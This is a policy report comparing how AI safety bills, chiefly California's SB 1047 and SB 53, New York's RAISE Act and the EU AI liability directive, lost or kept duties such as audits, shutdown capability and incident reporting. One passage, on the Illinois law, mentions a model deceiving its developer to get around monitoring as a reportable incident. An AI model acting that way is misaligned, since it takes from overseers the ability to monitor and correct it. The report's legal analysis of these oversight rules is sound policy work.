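# Which AI safety obligations get dropped: lessons from vetoed, withdrawn and weakened AI laws

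## How AI bills fail and what they ask companies to do

AI safety legislation requires companies to keep the AI systems they build or use from causing serious harm. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in several US states, the European Union and Canada drafted many such laws, but a good number never took effect as first written. Some duties disappeared early, while others stayed almost unchanged from draft to draft.

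In this report, a safety obligation is a legal duty on those who build or use AI to prevent harm, reveal it or hold someone responsible for it. An obligation is politically fragile if, whatever its merit, lawmakers are likely to remove, weaken or postpone it once the bill meets opposition. The duties fall on developers, the companies that build AI systems, and deployers, the companies that use them on or for other people. A bank that buys software to score loan applicants is a deployer.

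Most of the bills also fall into one of two groups. The first covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which statutes usually define by the computing power used to train them. A common threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. The drafters of these bills worried about disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The second group covers high-risk systems, which companies use where errors seriously affect people, as in hiring, credit or health care. These bills are meant to protect applicants from being turned away by a faulty or biased system.

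### Who can stop a bill

In nearly every US state, a bill must pass two chambers, each of which sends it to committees before the full membership votes. A committee on the bill's subject examines it, and an appropriations committee usually does too if the bill would cost the state money. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. With enough support, a bill can move through this process quickly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records one that completed it between 1 and 14 May.

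Committees stop bills with little publicity. In Colorado, they can "postpone indefinitely" a bill, which ends it for the session. They did this to three 2026 bills that would have restricted police access to potentially identifying data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* (2026). California's appropriations committees put bills with significant costs on a holding list called the "suspense file", then release or hold them in batches. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records a vote of seven to none in May 2024 to place SB 1047, California's best-known AI bill, on the file. The bill was later released.

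A governor's veto is hard to reverse. In California, an override needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In the Senate, that means 27 of 40 members (California State Senate, *Senate Supplemental File*, 2024). The legislature has 60 days, not counting joint recesses, to consider an override (California State Assembly, 2024).

In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, can each amend a proposal. Both have to adopt the same text, so either can stop a proposal by refusing to agree to it. The Commission can also withdraw its proposal while the other two are still working on it. Inside the Parliament, one committee leads on a proposal and appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's position, while other committees may give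 opinions.

### Six ways to lose an obligation

Legislators can remove an obligation by amendment while the rest of the bill advances. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists at least six amended versions of SB 1047 between May and late August 2024. One round of amendments in August removed a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

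A veto is blunter because California's governor must accept or reject a bill as a whole, except for spending bills. A veto therefore removes the duties the governor supports along with those he opposes. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the bill but also wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

The body that proposed a law may withdraw it, as the European Commission did with its AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to help people harmed by AI win compensation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced the planned withdrawal in February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission completed the withdrawal that October.

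Some bills fail without being voted down because the legislative session ends first. Canada's Bill C-27, which contained a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died on 6 January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, which formally closed the session (DLA Piper, *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again*, 2025). To be revived, such a bill must be reintroduced and pass three readings in each chamber (Blakes, *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament*, 2025). American bills also lapse when a session ends. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 bills and laws on labelling or tracing AI-generated content, almost all of them American, from 2022 to the start of 2025. Seven became law, and most of the other 36 lapsed because a session closed.

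Postponement keeps a duty in law but delays when it applies. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation moved that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

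An AI law can still fail after it is enacted, because the legislature can repeal it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) notes that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI statute in May 2026, before the statute had taken effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the replacement drops the requirement for impact assessments, which are documented studies of the harm an AI system might do in a given use. Federal law can also displace a state law, which lawyers call preemption.

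### Eight classes of obligation

The duties in these bills fall into eight classes. Most of the examples below come from three American texts on frontier models: the final version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024); its enacted successor SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*; and a 2026 Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The civil liability example comes from the EU's withdrawn directive, as the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page describes it.

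| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Publishing information | SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and limit severe risks. |
| Reporting incidents | Illinois gives a frontier developer 72 hours to tell the state about a critical safety incident. |
| Internal risk management and impact assessment | SB 1047 would have required a developer to put a written safety protocol into practice before it began training a model. |
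| Outside audit | From 2028 Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. |
| General duty of care, or a ban on unsafe release | SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. |
| Shutdown capability | SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to halt promptly both the training of a model and every copy under its control. |
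| Civil liability to victims | The EU directive would have let courts presume, unless the defendant showed otherwise, that an AI system had caused the damage. |
| Regulators and penalties | SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and fines tied to the cost of training. |

One document can carry several of these duties. SB 1047 required a developer to write and follow a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, and hire an outside auditor to check compliance. These count as three obligations because legislators could have removed any one and kept the other two.

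A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm, and a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Compliance is therefore harder to determine than with an obligation such as filing a report within 72 hours. SB 1047 would have let a court consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of firms with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The standard can rise as practice improves, but a company cannot be certain in advance that it has complied.

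The last two classes in the table determine who can hold a company to account and what it stands to lose, whereas the others prescribe safety practices. SB 1047 capped fines for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and fines for later violations at 30 per cent. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the bill's minimum for newly trained models, the caps were $10 million and $30 million.

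A few provisions are hard to place in any such classification. SB 1047 would also have protected employees who reported dangers and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a frontier model.

### Rules that act before harm and rules that act after it

Some obligations, such as audits, safety protocols and release bans, apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. The other approach is liability, under which a company chooses its own precautions but must pay if someone gets hurt. The prospect of paying is supposed to make it careful.

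Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between liability and safety rules set in advance. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their own risks better than officials do. Rules are preferable when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or might never be sued. Liability also tends to have lower administrative costs, because courts are needed only when harm occurs.

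Liability gives a company too little reason to take precautions when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so precautions costing up to that amount would be worth taking if they removed the risk. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, or $5 million if victims would manage to sue only half the time. Liability alone gives it no financial reason to spend more than that. Regulators, however, lack perfect information about the risk. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that using both together is generally better than using either alone. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies similar reasoning to frontier AI, arguing that tort law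 (the law of compensation for wrongs) "cannot prevent all harms" because it works after the event, and so needs regulation beside it.

Actual bills blur this distinction, because a duty can apply before harm occurs while its main penalty depends on harm. SB 1047, for example, required a developer to have its protocol in place before training began, but allowed the large fines only for a violation that led to death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that ignored its protocol without causing such harm or posing such a threat could have faced a court order, but not those fines. Legislators can therefore remove pre-harm enforcement, the power to penalise unsafe conduct before anyone has been hurt, while keeping every duty in the bill.

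Incident reporting also falls on both sides of the line, depending on how a bill defines an incident. Under SB 1047, incidents included events that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), even if nobody was injured. Under the Illinois law, unauthorised access to the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, while a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts without any injury if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Both texts set a 72-hour reporting deadline, but when weights are stolen, that period may start much later under the Illinois law.

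### Public and private enforcement

Someone also has to bring the case. In public enforcement, an official does this, usually the attorney general in US states. A statute can also allow private enforcement by giving injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue for themselves. Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's new frontier law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

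The choice between enforcement by the attorney general and private suits matters because an attorney general has a limited staff and many other statutes to enforce. Private suits do not depend on that office's priorities. Companies tend to fear them because thousands of potential plaintiffs are harder to predict than one public official. This dispute predates AI legislation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts twenty US states with comprehensive consumer-privacy statutes in force by January 2026, most of which leave enforcement to the attorney general and allow no private suits. California allows them only for data breaches. A federal privacy bill failed in 2024 over whether to allow private suits.

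Even if a statute has no private right of action, victims may still sue under ordinary tort or discrimination law, and SB 1047 expressly left other laws in place. But they often lack proof. Someone who blames an AI system for an injury has to show what the system did and that it caused the damage, while the company holds the records that would settle the matter. The EU directive addressed both difficulties through the presumption about causation and by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

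### What the order of losses might show

Amendments are the most informative kind of loss, because someone chose to remove some duties and keep others. Vetoes, withdrawals and expired sessions end every duty in a bill at once, so the loss of an audit requirement in a vetoed bill is poor evidence that anyone objected to audits. A repeal followed by a replacement falls between these cases, because readers can compare the two texts.

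Even a deliberate deletion can have several explanations. Legislators may have thought the duty unworkable, the companies that would have borne its cost may have been better organised than the people it would have protected, or the sponsor may have included it expecting to trade it away. Survival is also ambiguous, since a duty can last through every draft merely because it requires little beyond what companies already do. The drafts alone cannot show which explanation is right. That requires evidence of who asked for each change, what reason they gave, and whether the same duty fared any better in another legislature or year.

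## California's SB 1047: what was cut before the veto and what the veto ended

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In between, legislators rewrote the bill several times and published the drafts and much of their reasoning. They made the bill stricter in June and looser in August, but the version Newsom vetoed still contained some of its most demanding duties.

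### The February text

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, however little the training cost. It also covered models likely to perform about as well on standard benchmark tests, so a developer could not have escaped the bill by finding a cheaper way to build an equally capable model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* notes that the words "in 2024" had been left in the definition by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them.

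Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could exclude the possibility certified this to the state under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the other duties.

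A developer that could not rule out that its model was hazardous had to secure it against theft, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and adopt a written protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a hazardous model or that its safeguards would prevent a disaster. The developer also had to be able to shut down every copy of the model, and every model derived from it, on any computer it possessed or controlled, including rented ones.

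The February text also barred developers from starting training while there was an unreasonable risk that the finished model would cause a critical harm, the bill's term for disasters of this kind. This was probably the most severe clause in any version, since it could have stopped a model from being built, and the final bill has nothing like it. The February text's audit requirement was mild. Developers had to audit their own compliance, "including through third parties as appropriate".

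The Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology, would have written safety standards, accredited auditors and reviewed the developers' certificates. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, and the division would have published anonymised versions of their reports. It would have charged fees to cover its costs. It would also have helped advise the governor on when an AI incident might justify a state of emergency.

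The bill also imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. These applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, a speed at which 10^26 operations take about twelve days. When a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator had to establish who the customer was, how it paid and whether it intended to deploy such a model. The operator also had to be able to shut the cluster down in an emergency. Another clause, less related to safety, required cluster operators and developers that sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices.

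The February text required the attorney general to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. The caps on fines were already 10 and 30 per cent, but they were based on the model's whole development cost, excluding labour. The attorney general did not have to show that anyone had been harmed. A court could order a developer to delete a model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also protected employees who reported violations to the attorney general.

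### Stricter in June

By early June legislators had made two concessions. To be exempt from most duties, a developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one, as a marked-up draft from the California Legislature shows. Legislators also added a cost test, so that the bill covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, and they removed the clauses on comparable capability. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1.

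The first Assembly committee to take up SB 1047 proposed a series of amendments, most of which added to developers' duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), explains each amendment and lists the bill's main opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress.

The Chamber of Commerce had called the exemption illogical because developers had to say what a model could do before training it, but could not find out without training it. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption. It added that it made little sense to excuse some very large models from a bill that treated such models as inherently risky. After the change, every developer of a covered model owed the full set of duties.

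The committee also made outside audits compulsory. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a model. Earlier drafts had told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee consulted a dictionary, concluded that the word might require only an effort at self-restraint, and replaced it with a plain prohibition. It also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto other machines and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative.

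The committee narrowed the shutdown duty after the Chamber argued that developers might have to build an off switch into the model itself. Such a requirement would have been a serious problem for open-source developers, who cannot recall copies of a model once they publish its weights for anyone to download and change. The committee redefined a full shutdown so that developers could put the capability in the hardware and did not have to shut down derivatives outside their control. In its analysis, the committee told the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch".

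The committee called the requirements "not onerous" and pointed out that they broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to follow.

### The amendments of 15 August

Two weeks before the final votes, Wiener announced another round of changes. The fullest account is *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. This advocacy group co-sponsored the bill, so Calvin had an interest in presenting the changes as refinements. He attributes them to talks with industry, academics and open-source groups but rarely says which group wanted which change.

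Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sent its requests to Wiener in a letter on 23 July. It offered to support the bill if he abolished the Frontier Model Division, cut back enforcement before harm occurred, and made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. He did all three, at least in part. Anthropic also asked him to drop the checks on cloud customers, but he kept them. Eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom for a veto in a letter dated 15 August, so amendments could not have satisfied them.

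The amended bill required developers to send the attorney general a "statement of compliance" instead of certifying compliance under penalty of perjury. Calvin explained the change by saying that the bill should create no new criminal liability. Removing the perjury penalty mattered less in practice than it sounds, because California already had laws against filing false documents with public agencies, and the bill separately prohibited misleading statements about a safety protocol.

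Calvin attributes the abolition of the **Frontier Model Division** to stakeholders who feared "excessive institutional overhead". The bill instead gave the Government Operations Agency, an existing body, the three tasks he considered most important: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors. The June amendments had created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division. The board grew to nine members and would now supervise the agency's work on the bill.

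Some replacements were stronger than the original provisions. The earlier bill required developers to send their full protocols and audit reports to the Division. After the Division was cut, the bill instead required them to publish redacted versions and show the attorney general the originals on request. The agency's rules would have been binding on auditors, whereas the Division could only have offered guidance.

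The most consequential cut was to penalties before harm. Until August, the bill let the attorney general seek the percentage fines for any violation, but an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) required harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener changed the bill so that the fines required actual harm or an imminent threat, while injunctions followed California's ordinary rules. Calvin says the change answered concerns about "premature enforcement".

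The main remedy for a violation that caused no harm or imminent threat was now an injunction. Calvin acknowledges that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. A court might therefore not grant one over a missed audit.

The enrolled bill, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), kept some fines that did not depend on harm. They applied to cluster operators that failed to check their customers, auditors that broke the auditing rules and some violations of the whistleblower rules. A cluster operator could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million in total for related violations. By then, the base for the percentage fines had also shrunk from the whole non-labour cost of development to the cost of computing power alone.

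**Reasonable care.** Throughout the bill, "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care". Under the original wording, the protocol had to justify confidence that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The new wording concerns only the developer's conduct, so a careful developer that still could not vouch for its model would fail the original test but might pass the new one. Calvin justifies the change by saying that models can behave in unexpected ways and that no developer can foresee every harm. He adds that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law.

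With this change, legislators relaxed the standard for the second time, but they also made it clearer. The February text had required the Division to propose model jury instructions based on a list of considerations. Wiener now wrote a similar list into the bill, so that courts and developers would have it from the start.

**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on new data, usually for a particular purpose. The June text treated anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model as the developer of a new one. The August text applied this rule only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million, a figure no agency could change. Calvin presents the change as protecting the open-source ecosystem, where many small groups adapt models that others have released.

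The cost floor did little for the original developer, who could still face questions about what others had done with its model. The Assembly committee had raised this problem in June. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, a model might be altered with 65 million times less data than was used to train it, yet the original developer remained responsible for versions fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee so much. In August, Wiener partly addressed this by excluding harms that the developer's own work had neither caused nor materially enabled.

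Under the new threshold, the enrolled bill counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treats a copy fine-tuned for less as neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the original. The drafters may not have intended this, and other clauses still require the original developer to guard against unsafe modifications.

The remaining changes were smaller. Wiener removed the uniform price schedules after complaints from both start-ups and larger companies. Developers now had to record their safety tests before release instead of specifying them before training, since testing tends to change as the work goes on. One change made the bill stricter. Developers had been exempt from responsibility for harm that resulted from publicly accessible information, but the exemption now covered only information that an ordinary person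 could reasonably find. Calvin said it would no longer cover, for example, a model that pieced together obscure virology papers to help someone make a bioweapon.

### The bill that reached the governor

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the result as 41 to 9, perhaps from a count taken before every member had voted. The Journal also shows that 77 members answered the roll that morning, so at least 13 of them did not vote on SB 1047. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes, two-thirds of the 80-seat chamber and six more than the bill received. The Senate gave its final approval the next day.

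| Provision | February | After the June amendments | Sent to the governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly trained models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or comparable capability | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Standard | Exclude hazardous capability, or give reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Every year, from 2026 |
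| Release at unreasonable risk | Developer must "refrain" | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Shutdown | All copies in the developer's possession or control | Narrowed for open-source models | Copies the developer controls |
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Existing agency under a nine-member board |
| Percentage fines without harm or imminent threat | Yes | Yes | No |

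The veto ended two of the bill's most demanding duties, the outside audit and the shutdown capability, which were both still in the bill when it reached Newsom. The audit had become stricter in most respects since February. It was now compulsory and annual, and would start two years earlier than the committee had proposed, but developers no longer needed a certificate before release. Legislators had narrowed the shutdown duty, and the idea returned in a 2026 order on a "kill switch". The veto also ended the ban on unsafe release, the 72-hour incident reports and the checks on cloud customers.

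Before the veto, legislators had already dropped the restriction on training, the perjury clause, the separate regulator, the percentage fines for conduct that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat, and the price schedules. Apart from the price schedules, these were mostly provisions that would have let the state act early or punish severely. Legislators were more willing to keep developers' duties than the means of punishing breaches.

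By the end, whistleblower protection had grown to cover contractors and unpaid advisers, and developers had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates for the person who had complained. Employees could also report a dangerous model that was too small for the bill to cover. The August changes cut this back only slightly, by letting contractors' staff use the developer's channel so that contractors did not need their own.

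The August concessions won over few of the large companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom in a letter of 21 August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes an earlier letter in which a Meta vice president, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers that the bill would endanger open-source models, fragment regulation and "rely on standards that do not exist". Wiener could not resolve Meta's objection to any state law on frontier models by deleting individual provisions, such as the one on perjury.

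### The veto message and the argument about size

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's use of size to decide which models to cover, rather than to the audit or the shutdown duty. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. He thought it should have considered whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

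These two objections, that the bill covered too little and that it covered too much, are compatible if a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. A rule based on size would then miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones.

The bill's supporters had conceded part of this before the veto. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that models trained with a tenth of the threshold computing power might become capable of critical harm, and that models at the threshold might be harmless. Its answer was to let the state revise the threshold. Under the final bill, the Government Operations Agency would have had to update it by January 2027 and every year after, in line with technical developments and scientific research. The bill therefore partly provided what Newsom asked for when he wrote that "adaptability is critical".

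It did so only partly, because the agency could not change the $100 million cost test, and a newly trained model was covered only if it met both tests. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If the price of computing then halved, a developer could use twice as many operations before the bill applied, whatever computing threshold the agency had set. The committee had noticed the problem and said the legislature might have to lower the cost figure itself. Newsom's warning about smaller models is therefore strongest against the cost test, which supporters cited as proof that start-ups had nothing to fear.

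The February text would have been less open to Newsom's criticism. It covered models of comparable capability even if they used less computing power, and it exempted large models whose developers could show that they were not hazardous. Legislators removed the first provision while narrowing the bill, and the second after the Chamber of Commerce called it unworkable. The bill's coverage then depended almost entirely on model size. Newsom might still have vetoed the earlier version, which included a new regulator and a perjury clause.

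Newsom's alternative was to regulate AI systems according to how people use them. This works for hiring or lending, where the harm comes from a particular decision about a particular person. It works less well for the disasters SB 1047 addressed, because a general-purpose model has no single use, and a thief who steals its weights can use them in ways the developer never offered. The bill therefore applied many of its duties before training or release, when the eventual uses are still unknown. The duties fell on the model's developer, and a business that merely used the model, for example by building a simple product on it, had none.

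Timing was also in dispute. The Assembly committee had quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that governments would almost certainly act too late if they waited for concrete harms before regulating frontier AI. Newsom was more worried about rules that might curtail innovation while the technology was "still in its infancy". In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early measures based on thin evidence might prove useless, but that waiting for better evidence might leave society unprepared.

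Wiener said the veto left the companies with voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce. Newsom said he was already working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers and industry leaders, Axios reported. The following year, Wiener introduced SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure.

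## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: disclosure in place of prohibition

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to advise California on governing frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its final report in June 2025. Over the next nine months, California and New York enacted laws on frontier models, but neither law prohibits companies from releasing a dangerous model.

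### The case for transparency first

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It cited a 2024 index of openness that gave 14 large developers average scores of 47 per cent for disclosing risks, 31 per cent for disclosing what they did about those risks and 15 per cent for disclosing the effects of their models in use. The report argued that without such information, legislators cannot tell whether they need stricter rules, and officials cannot direct their limited enforcement resources well.

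Disclosure also looked like a light burden, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. The group thought the industry's disclosure practices were so immature that companies could reveal more with little risk to security or trade secrets. As a warning, it pointed to the tobacco and oil companies, which had hidden from the public their own research on the harm their products did.

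Some of the group's other historical examples support requiring specific safety measures rather than disclosure. The group praised building codes, which it called "extremely prescriptive", and the federal requirement that new cars have seat belts.

The group did not think disclosure was enough either. Its motto was "trust but verify", and it wrote that transparency often needs separate verification before it makes anyone accountable. Developers can disclose only what they know, so the group wanted outside researchers to test models too. It wanted the law to protect those researchers, because companies' terms of service often prohibit such research. It suggested protecting employees who report dangers even when their employer has broken no law. It also favoured an incident-reporting system like those in medicine and transport, through which governments learn of malfunctions and near misses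 as well as injuries.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

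SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of model weights. The law sets no standard for any of these, but the developer must follow its published framework. If it doesn't, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, even if no one has been hurt. SB 53 therefore restored the pre-harm enforcement that legislators had mostly cut from SB 1047, though with much smaller maximum fines.

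Companies can also revise their promises. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that gives expert help with making pathogens, and then builds one. It could rewrite the promise, release the model and explain the change up to a month later. It would have to disclose the risk sooner, because a large developer must publish a transparency report summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. It may redact these summaries to protect trade secrets or public safety.

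Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

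The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If a court finds that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel.

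The civil penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law without risking a fine under that clause.

### What SB 53 lost on the way

The Senate passed a smaller version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. According to California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly later added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. In July, the Assembly committee that had rewritten much of SB 1047 the year before took up the expanded bill and added several duties based on the working group's report.

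One dropped requirement was that large developers hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). It would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The audit would have been narrower than the independent testing the working group had described, because an auditor could have certified that a company was following its protocol even if the protocol was poor.

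The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final Assembly vote, lists its removal first among thirteen recent amendments and gives no reason for it. Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. The attorney general could no longer use regulations to update which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology would recommend changes to the legislature each year.

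Some of the less conspicuous cuts were in the definitions. The July text counted any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. The enacted law counts it only if it results in death or bodily injury, so developers need not report the kind of near miss that the working group had wanted reporting systems to catch. The July text also covered the risk that a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, whereas the enacted definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition did become broader in one respect, since a risk now qualifies as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, down from 100.

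The July text would also have required a developer to explain its reasoning if it released a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The enacted law requires only summaries of the assessments and their results. The committee had wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a crisis. That disclosure was all that remained of SB 1047's shutdown duty, and it is not among the ten subjects of the final framework.

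Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, thanked Wiener for reducing the detail that frameworks had to contain, but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to the revenue test, arguing that a small company, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, could build a dangerous model. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size.

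Anthropic supported the bill. It told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and would prevent them from doing less under competitive pressure. The Assembly passed the final version by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The RAISE Act before it reached the governor

New York's legislators were working on a stricter bill at the same time. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores introduced the bill with a memo that called for AI companies to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Legislators had dropped two of these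 four demands by the time the bill passed in June 2025.

The March text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required an annual independent audit, starting as soon as the law took effect, and publication of a redacted report. It protected employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was obeying the law. Bores's office said that New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section. That may be true of ordinary retaliation, but the working group had warned that existing protections often depend on a violation of law, and a dangerous release may be legal.

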